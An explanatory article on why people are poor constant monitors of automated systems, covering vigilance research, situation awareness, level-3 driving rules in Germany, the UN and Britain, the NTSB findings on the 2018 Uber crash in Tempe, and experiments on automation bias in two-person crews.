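# Awareness, shared-watch and staffing rules in place of constant human monitoring of autonomous systems

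## Why people are poor constant monitors, and three alternatives

Constant monitoring is a duty to watch a system without a break and to step in at once when something goes wrong. Many safety rules for automated machines assign this duty to someone, such as the driver of a car that steers itself, the lookout on a ship, or the employee behind the wheel of a self-driving test car. The duty is appealing because it puts a responsible person next to the machine at every moment, but psychologists have seen since the 1940s that people are bad at this kind of watching.

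Regulators and designers have therefore tried other kinds of rule. Some let the person stop watching but require them to stay ready to act. Others put two people on the same watch, or require the operating company to employ enough staff for its busiest hours. These rules also rest on assumptions about human attention, so the research on watchkeeping applies to them as much as to the duty of constant monitoring.

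### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study the problem for the Royal Air Force in 1943. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory task he devised. For two hours, an observer watched a pointer move in regular steps, like a clock hand, over a plain white background and had to report its occasional double jumps.

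*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the attention of tank crews, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, meaning that people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they keep watch.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth also found he could reduce or remove the decrement with a telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging the observer to be especially attentive had no effect, which counts against any rule that consists mainly of an instruction to pay attention.

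### How large the decrement is, and how general

According to a 1974 review by Teichner, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites, the decline is complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Researchers have long disputed what exactly declines. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to watchkeeping in the early 1960s, separates two reasons for a missed target. One is lower sensitivity, which means the watcher has become worse at telling targets from everything else. Sensitivity is written as d′, the distance between the average impressions that targets and non-targets make, divided by the standard deviation of those impressions. The other is a stricter criterion, which means the watcher sees as well as before but wants stronger evidence before reporting a target.

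Reviews in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline in detection to a stricter criterion. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity itself usually fell, with an average effect size of 0.71 (the drop from the first period of the watch to the last, divided by a measure of the random variation in the scores). Thomson and colleagues later disputed that interpretation because watchers raise almost no false alarms in an easy task, so a stricter criterion can only lower the number of hits, and the formula then shows a false loss of sensitivity. In their experiment, people had to pick out the names of four-legged animals, and one group also saw the names of animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure properly. When they calculated sensitivity from only the targets and these lures, it held steady, while the criterion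 still became stricter. Klein and Feltmate accept the warning about false alarms but think it does not justify dismissing sensitivity loss altogether. They also suggest that watchers may stop paying attention for stretches of time.

Missing a submarine is equally dangerous whether the observer was too cautious to report it or too dull to notice it, so for a safety rule the dispute matters mainly for the choice of remedy. One explanation of the stricter criterion is that observers begin by expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn the actual rate. If this also happens outside the laboratory, people who supervise a machine that fails once in several months will learn to expect no failures, and rest will not change that expectation.

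The vigilance decrement is not universal. Jerison asked observers to monitor three displays at once and found that performance declined from the first signal onward. Adams and his associates had observers watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, though the observers missed signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* compares these results and calls the effect of complexity perplexing. Hemmerich and colleagues add that the usual curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes groups much better than individuals. A rule that caps every watch at thirty minutes would therefore be based on average performance, which may not match an individual observer's.

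Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argued that psychologists partly create the decrement in the laboratory by forcing people to monitor something they would never choose to monitor. There are too few studies of real work to settle the question. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counts 608 studies of the decrement in the Medline index, only four of them from real workplaces. One of the four, a brief report that omits the number of participants, found a decrement among radar operators after 30 minutes when they searched for submarines and after 45 minutes when they searched for aircraft. Another found none among 16 radar operators who had simulated targets mixed into live air traffic. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a mammography study in which readers' sensitivity did not fall with time, perhaps because missing a cancer matters more to them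 than missing a clock jump would. They cite studies of automated driving as evidence against Hancock, since drivers' detection of critical events does decline in realistic conditions.

Hancock's objection is much weaker when applied to a safety rule, because a legal duty to watch at all times forces people to keep watch, just as an experimenter does. If being forced to watch causes the decrement, the law will cause it too. The size of the effect in a given job remains uncertain, and nobody should assume that Mackworth's 10 percent applies to a car or a control room.

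### Bainbridge's ironies

Time on watch is only part of the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what work remains for people after engineers have automated a process, mainly in industrial control rooms. A designer who thinks of the operator as unreliable will automate every task he can and leave the operator the tasks he could not work out how to automate. The operator must then check that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not, and people are in a poor position to do either.

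On checking, she took the vigilance studies at their strongest and called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible" beyond about half an hour. That goes further than a 10 percent fall in detection warrants. Her other points do not depend on it, though:

- An automatic alarm can do the noticing, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm itself has failed.
- Operators stop checking equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers who make them keep a written log gain little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in.
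- A computer that decides faster than a person, and on more variables, leaves the person no way to check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, and engineers may have installed the computer precisely because human judgement was not good enough.

The second of these points is close to what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or actions without enough checking. The vigilance decrement grows over minutes on watch, and a break relieves it. Automation bias comes from confidence in the machine, so a person can show it in the first minute of a shift, and it probably needs a different remedy.

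Taking over is even harder. Manual skill fades without practice, and a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may now overshoot and make the process oscillate. The operator also lacks knowledge of the plant's current state, which operators build up by controlling it. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must act at once has no time for this. Something has usually gone wrong when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

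In her paper, she argues from earlier studies and plant practice, not from a new experiment. Her argument explains why constant monitoring so often disappoints even when fatigue is not the problem. Attention alone would not give the watcher the practice or current knowledge needed to take over.

### Awareness, and how researchers measure it

Later researchers used the term "situation awareness" for the up-to-date knowledge that Bainbridge's operators lacked. The engineer Mica Endsley gave the standard definition in 1988 and repeats it in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*. Situation awareness has three levels. A person perceives the relevant things around them, understands what they mean, and projects what they will do in the near future. A driver reaches the first level by seeing brake lights ahead, the second by understanding that the whole lane is stopping, and the third by foreseeing that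 the lorry behind will not stop in time.

Endsley also reports that poor situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88 percent of the major-airline accidents from 1989 to 1992 that involved human error. Such figures helped make the idea popular, but investigators assign causes after the event, when they can almost always find something the people involved were unaware of. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) records that critics have called situation awareness merely a label for a collection of different mental activities. The concept is useful mostly because researchers can test for it.

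The best-known test is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter runs a simulation, freezes it at a moment the participant cannot predict, and asks questions at all three levels, such as what the aircraft's altitude is, whether that is where it should be, and what it will be in a minute. The experimenter scores the answers against the true state of the simulation. In one flight-simulator experiment, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions on paper over six freezes of up to five minutes each. They had to turn to the right to write so that they could not look at the flight displays, and their score was the number of correct answers.

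Moens and colleagues gathered 14 systematic reviews of measures of awareness. Across 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that theory predicted in 85.5 percent of cases, and in 94 percent of the 64 studies that used the method as its designer intended. These figures are good, but they partly measure agreement with what the experimenters expected to find. A rival technique, in which people answer the questions while the task continues, detected the expected difference in only 64 percent of cases. People's own ratings of their awareness did worst. Most studies found no significant correlation between those ratings and the answers to factual questions, and the ratings seem to track confidence and workload instead.

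A person's sincere statement that they were aware of the situation is weak evidence that they were. SAGAT gives better evidence but requires pausing the scenario, and *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* notes that these interruptions may make it hard to use in real traffic. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* treats measuring the awareness of remote supervisors of vehicles as an unsolved problem. Regulators can therefore require awareness, but they have to infer compliance from simulator tests or from indirect signs, such as where the person was looking.

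### Three replacements for the constant watch

An awareness duty lets a person stop watching but requires them to know enough and be ready enough to act when needed. For example, a driver may read while the car drives itself on a motorway, provided they take the wheel when the car gives a takeover request, the signal to resume driving. The rule assumes that a distracted person can become aware enough in the time between the signal and when they must act.

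Shared monitoring means that two or more people watch the same system or confirm the same decision. In the English breast-screening programme, two expert readers examine each woman's mammograms separately, and each indicates whether she should return for further tests. This assumes that the two readers do not miss the same cancers. If each missed one cancer in ten and their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same cancer only once in a hundred, but if they always missed the same ones, the second reader would add nothing. Both readers normally go through a batch in the same order, so any decline in vigilance would affect their reading of the same women's images. *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, a trial in 44 screening centres, addressed this by having one reader work forwards and the other backwards. Changing the order cannot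 help if each watcher relaxes because the other is there, a problem that experiments on pairs of watchers have examined.

Load-based staffing sets the number of staff by the expected workload, especially at the busiest times. A driverless-taxi company might have to keep enough people on shift to answer every stranded car during a citywide power cut, as San Francisco's blackout showed. The company needs to forecast the peak and have people who are fit to work when it comes. The usual measure of workload is utilisation, the share of an operator's time taken up by tasks that need attention. If an operator receives ten requests an hour and each takes three minutes, utilisation is 50 percent. If a single event triples the requests, the operator has ninety minutes of work every hour and the backlog grows by ten requests an hour, a shortfall that an average over a quiet month would not show.

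Bainbridge remarked that an operator needs to be less loaded than average at takeover, which is an argument for such spare capacity, but it leaves people idle for most of the day. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which both low and high mental load produced a marked vigilance decrement while an intermediate load produced none, though other work has not always reproduced this result. A company that staffs for its most demanding hour may therefore need to give its people useful work during the others.

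### The objection to the awareness duty

Of the three alternatives, the awareness duty departs furthest from the old rule. An objection to it follows from the definition of awareness, because people become aware of a situation largely by looking at it. Someone whom the law excuses from looking will, within minutes, have only a rough, outdated picture of the situation. Telling that person to remain aware does not help, so alerts and displays have to restore their awareness in time for them to act.

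Alerts can do part of this well. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that watchers detect stronger or longer-lasting signals more reliably, and that they do better with sounds than with lights, and better still with both together. A loud tone with a flashing light will get most people's attention. But that is only the start of the first of Endsley's levels, because the person knows that something is wrong but must still find out what it is and where it is heading.

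How much this matters depends on the time available, and Bainbridge offered a rough way to sort the cases. If stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should stop itself. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and then act. If a failure unfolds somewhat faster, operators need responses practised in a simulator until they take little thought, which leaves time for diagnosis. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she thought only a reliable automatic response would do. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. An awareness duty fits the slower cases. Drivers on a motorway have only seconds, and experiments have measured how they use that time.

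Her question about the alarm is more pressing under an awareness duty. A person who monitors constantly may at least happen to see a fault that the machine has missed. Under an awareness duty, the person is allowed to read until the machine calls for action, so when the machine fails to detect a fault, the only person who could have noticed it may be reading.

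## Cars whose driver may look away but must stay ready

With ordinary driver assistance, a car can steer, brake and accelerate by itself, but the driver must supervise it constantly. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this level 2 on its six-step scale of driving automation. At level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may stop watching but must resume driving when the car signals. According to a rule text on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex, only an automated driving system may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can manage every situation reasonably expected in its intended conditions without further input. Level 3 thus replaces constant monitoring with a duty to stay aware, which Germany was early to write into law.

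### The German duty to stay ready

According to a research paper from the German Bundestag, level 3 driving was unlawful, or at least legally doubtful, until 2016. A change to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic took effect for Germany in March 2016, and sections 1a and 1b of the Road Traffic Act followed on 21 June 2017.

Section 1b, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), permits drivers to turn away from the traffic and from control of the vehicle while the automated function is driving. In return they must stay *wahrnehmungsbereit*, literally "ready to perceive", so that they can meet a second duty at any time. That second duty is to take back control without delay in two cases:

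- The system requests it.
- The driver recognises, or because of obvious circumstances has to recognise, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer hold.

Being ready to perceive a warning requires much less than being aware of the traffic. A driver absorbed in a novel can comply with the law without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane, provided they would notice a warning. The law relies on the takeover request, and the seconds after it, to make the driver aware of the traffic.

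The second case only partly addresses the problem of a fault that the machine has missed. One example of use outside the intended conditions is a function approved for motorways that is still running on a country road. A burst tyre or several other drivers sounding their horns would presumably also be obvious to a driver who is reading. A slow drift towards the lane marking probably would not be. After a crash, a court will decide whether the problem was obvious, but by then everyone will know what went wrong.

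Drivers carry much of the legal risk. Under section 1a, whoever activates the function remains the driver even while the car steers itself. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper from the parliament's research service, explains that the law presumes the driver is at fault for damage unless they prove they took due care. The vehicle's keeper is liable regardless of fault, so victims still have someone to claim from. The car stores its position, the times at which the system was in use and any takeover requests, which helps to settle whether the driver reacted late or the system malfunctioned. This record is much less useful for deciding whether a driver who received no request should have noticed a problem anyway.

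The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, objected that the original draft placed the remaining risks largely on the driver. vzbv's *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), a statement by the federation of German consumer organisations, complained that the draft did not define when a takeover request counts as timely. The Act still requires only that the car can signal the need to take over with "sufficient" time in reserve, and a technical regulation has to specify how long that is.

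### From the availability check to a standstill

UN Regulation 157 covers what it calls Automated Lane Keeping Systems. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record, 2020). It first limited these systems to 60 km/h. In June 2022 the responsible UN forum adopted amendments that raised the limit to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022). The driver can activate a system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which in practice means motorways.

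The United Nations' amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires the driver to stay available, in the seat with the belt fastened. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles, the car issues a takeover request. The car also checks for signs that the driver could respond, such as blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or an input to the controls. If it has not detected at least two different signs in the past 30 seconds, it immediately gives a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

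The timing of a request to take over depends on its cause. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if nobody responds. For roadworks, bad weather, a lost load or a failure that affects the system's ability to meet the regulation, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

A request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The car must immediately shut off any film or game on its own displays, though it presumably can't do the same on the driver's phone. Within four seconds, the warning must become more insistent and include something the driver can feel. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down.

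If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, the regulation's term for the procedure that brings it to a minimal risk condition. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Cars approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. Other cars may stop in their own lane, which is unsafe on a busy motorway.

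At 130 km/h a car travels 36.1 metres each second, so it covers about 361 metres in the ten seconds. Braking steadily to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres.

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 202 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car can take longer to detect an unresponsive driver. If a manufacturer uses the longest permitted intervals, a driver who passes out just after showing signs of being available may go unnoticed for 30 seconds. The warning can last another 15 seconds and the takeover request another ten, so the car could travel for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it starts to stop. It is still driving itself during this time, so the delay is dangerous mainly if the system is already impaired.

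Half a kilometre would be far too much if the driver were the defence against a sudden obstacle. Under the regulation, however, the car has to deal with emergencies itself. It must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, provided nobody has just cut into the gap. For a slower vehicle that does cut in, the regulation gives a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision is more than

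v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the difference in speed. This corresponds to braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, v is 10 m/s and the threshold is 1.18 seconds. No driver who has been reading could help in that time. This division of work between car and driver is much the one Bainbridge proposed.

Letting the driver look away works only if the car can detect its own limits. The regulation requires the car to check itself continuously and to detect every situation in which it has to hand back control. A self-check can find a failed sensor more easily than a misinterpretation of data from a working one.

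### Britain's user-in-charge

The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that systems of this kind also need approval under Regulation 157 in Britain, but British law treats the person in the driving seat differently. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls that person the user-in-charge, meaning someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is engaged.

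The Act counts a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore cannot get authorisation for a car that is safe only because somebody is watching. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives, and a company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible instead. The user keeps other duties, such as making sure the car is insured.

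The car may end this arrangement with a transition demand, the British term for a takeover request. The car must give the user enough time to prepare, keep driving safely in the meantime, and respond safely if the user does nothing. The user's immunity ends when that time runs out, even if the user has not touched the wheel.

The British and German approaches differ most when the car misses a fault. In their joint report of 2022, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission recommended that the user-in-charge should have to be receptive to a transition demand, but that nobody should rely on the user to respond to events without one. The German driver must also act on obvious circumstances. The German rule may occasionally prompt a useful intervention, but drivers cannot know in advance how much they must notice while doing something else the law allows. The British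 approach is more consistent with the research on attention, but it relies more on the authorities' judgement that the car can manage alone. In June 2025 the British government said it aimed to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so the two rules cannot yet be compared in everyday use.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Both laws depend on what drivers can do in the seconds after a request to take over. In most experiments, a participant sits in a driving simulator and does something else while the car drives, until a warning sounds. The simplest result to measure is takeover time, the time from the warning until the driver steers, brakes or otherwise takes control.

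*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of cars at level 2 or above. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. They were slower if they were holding a device or doing a visual task, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Conditions with a slow average also had a wide spread, so the average is least useful for judging the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety.

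How quickly drivers take over depends partly on urgency. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control at 70 mph when nothing dangerous was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The slowest took far longer than the ten seconds in Regulation 157, but might have been faster in an emergency. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers using a tablet computer either five or seven seconds before they reached a hazard. Those with less time decided faster but generally made worse manoeuvres, so a short takeover time can be a sign of a bad takeover.

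Understanding the traffic takes longer. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road from the driver's position, lasting between one and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to about seven to 12 seconds, and their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Placing the cars corresponds roughly to what Endsley calls perception. Drivers also need to judge relative speed to foresee where the other cars will be. At 130 km/h, a car travels 722 metres in 20 seconds.

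These participants only had to look at a screen. A driver who has to put down a book and find the pedals might need more time. But a driver who only has to stay in lane behind a lorry travelling at a steady speed needs to know much less than the test required, so a takeover before 20 seconds is not necessarily dangerous.

Drivers also need time to regain steady control of the car. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) compared simulator drivers who got control back at regular intervals with others who got it back after looking away from the road for a certain time. Drivers steered more steadily when they could predict the handover, but in both conditions they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane. On a real motorway, a request to take over may come after weeks without one, which is closer to the unpredictable condition.

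Ten seconds is therefore ample for most people to reach the controls, barely enough for them to take in the layout of the traffic, and too short for them to steer steadily. Drivers may also use less than the full ten seconds, because Regulation 157 allows the system to hand over as soon as the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a request and appears attentive. A conscientious driver who does this after three seconds loses seven seconds of automated driving that could have been spent looking around. The regulation permits the car to keep correcting the steering after the handover and reduce this help gradually, which fits Merat's result well, but does not require it.

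### What a camera can show

Under the regulation, the car must check whether the driver is available before it issues a takeover request. Blinking and a head movement can be enough to show this. At the handover, the car must check whether the driver is attentive. A driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, are looking at the mirrors, or have their head turned mainly towards the driving task.

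A camera is well suited to the first check because it can tell a person who is awake from an empty seat or closed eyes, and someone who is awake will usually hear an alarm. Open eyes are not evidence that a driver is aware of the traffic, and the regulation does not treat them as such, since the law permits drivers to read and their eyes are open when they do.

The second check, tracking the driver's gaze, is closer to measuring awareness but still a poor substitute. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The researchers told the drivers about the system's limits and their own responsibility, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. When the car then failed to react to an object in its path, either a stationary car or a large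 bag, 21 of the 76 crashed into it while looking at it, so a gaze camera would have classed them all as attentive.

That crash rate does not apply to level 3, because these drivers expected the car to deal with the object and received no takeover request to alert them that it could not. The experiment does show that gaze direction is not enough to determine whether drivers understand what they are looking at or know that they must act. A camera can therefore enforce the duty to stay ready reasonably well, but it cannot confirm that a driver is fit to take over at a given moment.

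### Two approvals and two withdrawals

Experience on the road might have answered some of these questions, but people outside the companies can examine little of it. By the end of May 2026, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages counted two German approvals of level 3 systems under Regulation 157. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot in its S-Class and EQS, at first up to 60 km/h and from 2025 up to 95 km/h, in the right-hand motorway lane behind another vehicle. BMW offered Personal Pilot L3 in its 7 Series, including the electric i7, up to 60 km/h. Both systems' top speeds were well below the 130 km/h that the regulation allows. Each system cost about €6,000 extra.

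Nobody has published how many buyers paid for either system. Germany's vehicle authority registered hundreds of new cars in the two model ranges after the approvals, but its figures do not show which had the option. The public therefore does not know how many equipped cars are in use or how often their drivers failed to respond to a takeover request. No series of accidents is known, but this is weak evidence of safety because the number of kilometres driven is also unknown.

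Both manufacturers dropped the option early in 2026. Mercedes-Benz said in January that it would not put level 3 into new cars for the time being, and press reports pointed to high cost relative to demand. BMW gave a similar reason and, according to the press, also mentioned the limited conditions in which drivers could use the system. These commercial reasons are not evidence that drivers failed to take over safely. Still, customers get little for €6,000 if they can look away only in slow or moderate motorway traffic, and those limits exist partly for safety. Both companies have returned to level 2 systems, which require drivers to watch the road all the time.

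## The Tempe crash and the second person in the test car

Companies that test unfinished self-driving software on public roads usually put someone behind the wheel to watch it constantly, because it will make mistakes its engineers have not foreseen. In autumn 2017, the ride-hailing company Uber cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. About five months later, one of these cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while a television show was streaming on the operator's phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

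### From two people to one

Under Uber's original rules, one person sat in the driver's seat, watched the road and stayed ready to take over. An "event tagger" sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with a tablet that made notes quicker to enter. Uber told investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road.

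The remaining operator had to watch both the road and the software, record unusual events on the tablet, and take control in an emergency. Uber also required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. They could drive for up to ten hours and had to take a break after at most four and a half, although vigilance usually declines within the first half hour.

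The operator in the Tempe crash had started her training as a tagger and switched to the single-operator job on 25 October 2017. Uber gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of that year. After the switch, she completed the same test route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's cars had covered it about 50,000 times in all. That much repetition could teach an operator to expect that nothing would happen.

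### The last six seconds

On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself along North Mill Avenue at about 44 mph. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at a place without a crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's records and footage from its inward-facing camera to put the software's output and the operator's gaze on the same timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
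|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object and the software labels it a vehicle, outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | New label: bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | New label: "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it | Looking down |
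| 1.2 | New label: bicycle, fully in the car's path; a one-second pause in braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 | Pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Pause ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Software disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

The sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software could not predict her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions and tracked her as a new object, so it never detected that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, though they trained their operators to expect them.

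Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber's engineers were relying on the operator to do so, but the software gave no alert when the pause began, and the operator was relying on the car. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limit of 7 m/s², it would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

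Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also recreated the encounter on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle. A standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

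The operator had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive began. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came one lap before the crash, on the same stretch of North Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes or so she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no such activity.

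The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. It found no evidence of fatigue. A gradual decline in vigilance cannot be the main explanation either, because the phone was in place before the car left the garage. The Board attributed the distraction to automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias and means inadequate monitoring of a machine that rarely fails. It cited research in which people were worse at detecting failures when failures were rarer.

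### What the Board blamed

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her. It also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the impaired pedestrian's decision to cross where she did and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

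Uber could have discovered the phone use, because every car had a camera pointing at the operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Other operators probably broke the ban without being caught. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's recordings before the crash.

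The Board concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more to do when it cut the crew from two people to one. In the Board's view, a second person might have noticed the hazard and would have reminded the driver of their responsibilities. This is a judgement about what a colleague could have done and does not rest on a comparison of accident rates in cars with one and two people.

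The reminder was probably the more valuable of the two. An attentive operator alone would have had two to four seconds to react. In the same time, a passenger who saw the pedestrian would have had to recognise the danger and shout, and the operator would then have had to look up, understand and brake. The tagger might also have been looking at the laptop. But a colleague in the next seat would almost certainly have noticed half an hour of television, and the operator would have been less likely to start watching it. That benefit depends on the colleague's willingness to object, and two bored people may also distract each other.

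### Two people again, and California's test driver

Uber suspended its road tests the day after the crash. When it resumed them in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a top speed of 25 mph, each car again carried two people. The person in the driver's seat now only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The person beside them entered the notes and acted as a backup monitor.

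Uber limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. Uber also reactivated Volvo's emergency braking, removed the one-second pause and made its software keep an object's history when the label changed. Because Uber made so many changes at once and drove at much lower speeds, nobody could have worked out from its later record how much the second person contributed.

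Regulators have kept the constant watch for cars at this stage. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) revised its rules for autonomous vehicles in 2026 and clarified what it expects of a test driver. In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department lists three things the driver must monitor:

- what is happening around the vehicle
- how the vehicle's steering, braking and similar functions are responding
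- how the automated driving system responds to its surroundings and carries out the driving

The driver must also be able to take over immediately whenever safety requires it. This amounts to full constant monitoring. It is hard to see what else a regulator could demand for a prototype, because an awareness duty works only if the system can detect its own limits. The software in the Tempe car recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip.

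The California DMV also stopped requiring companies to report every time autonomous mode was switched off, because the counts included routine and precautionary interventions and were of little use for judging safety. Companies must now report takeovers made in response to a failure that prevents the system from driving reliably. This may be a better measure of the software, but it doesn't measure the watcher's lapses, which usually go unrecorded unless there is a crash. Evidence on whether a second watcher would catch those lapses has to come from laboratory studies.

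### Experiments on shared monitoring

People often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, particularly when nobody can tell who contributed what. Psychologists call this social loafing. Two watchers may not be much better than one, both because of social loafing and because automation bias may lead them to trust the same machine.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the second possibility in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They compared two-person crews with people working alone and counted two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to respond to a problem because the automated aid has not pointed it out. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction although other information contradicts it. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This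 is discouraging for test drivers because the Tempe operator made an omission error. Mosier and colleagues later studied aircrews and also found no obvious advantage for teams.

In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, Skitka gave people the same tasks with and without an automated aid. They responded correctly 88.67 percent of the time with it and 83.68 percent without it. The omission errors, however, occurred because people had the aid. Automation can thus raise average performance while making people worse at handling its failures, which are the reason for having a watcher.

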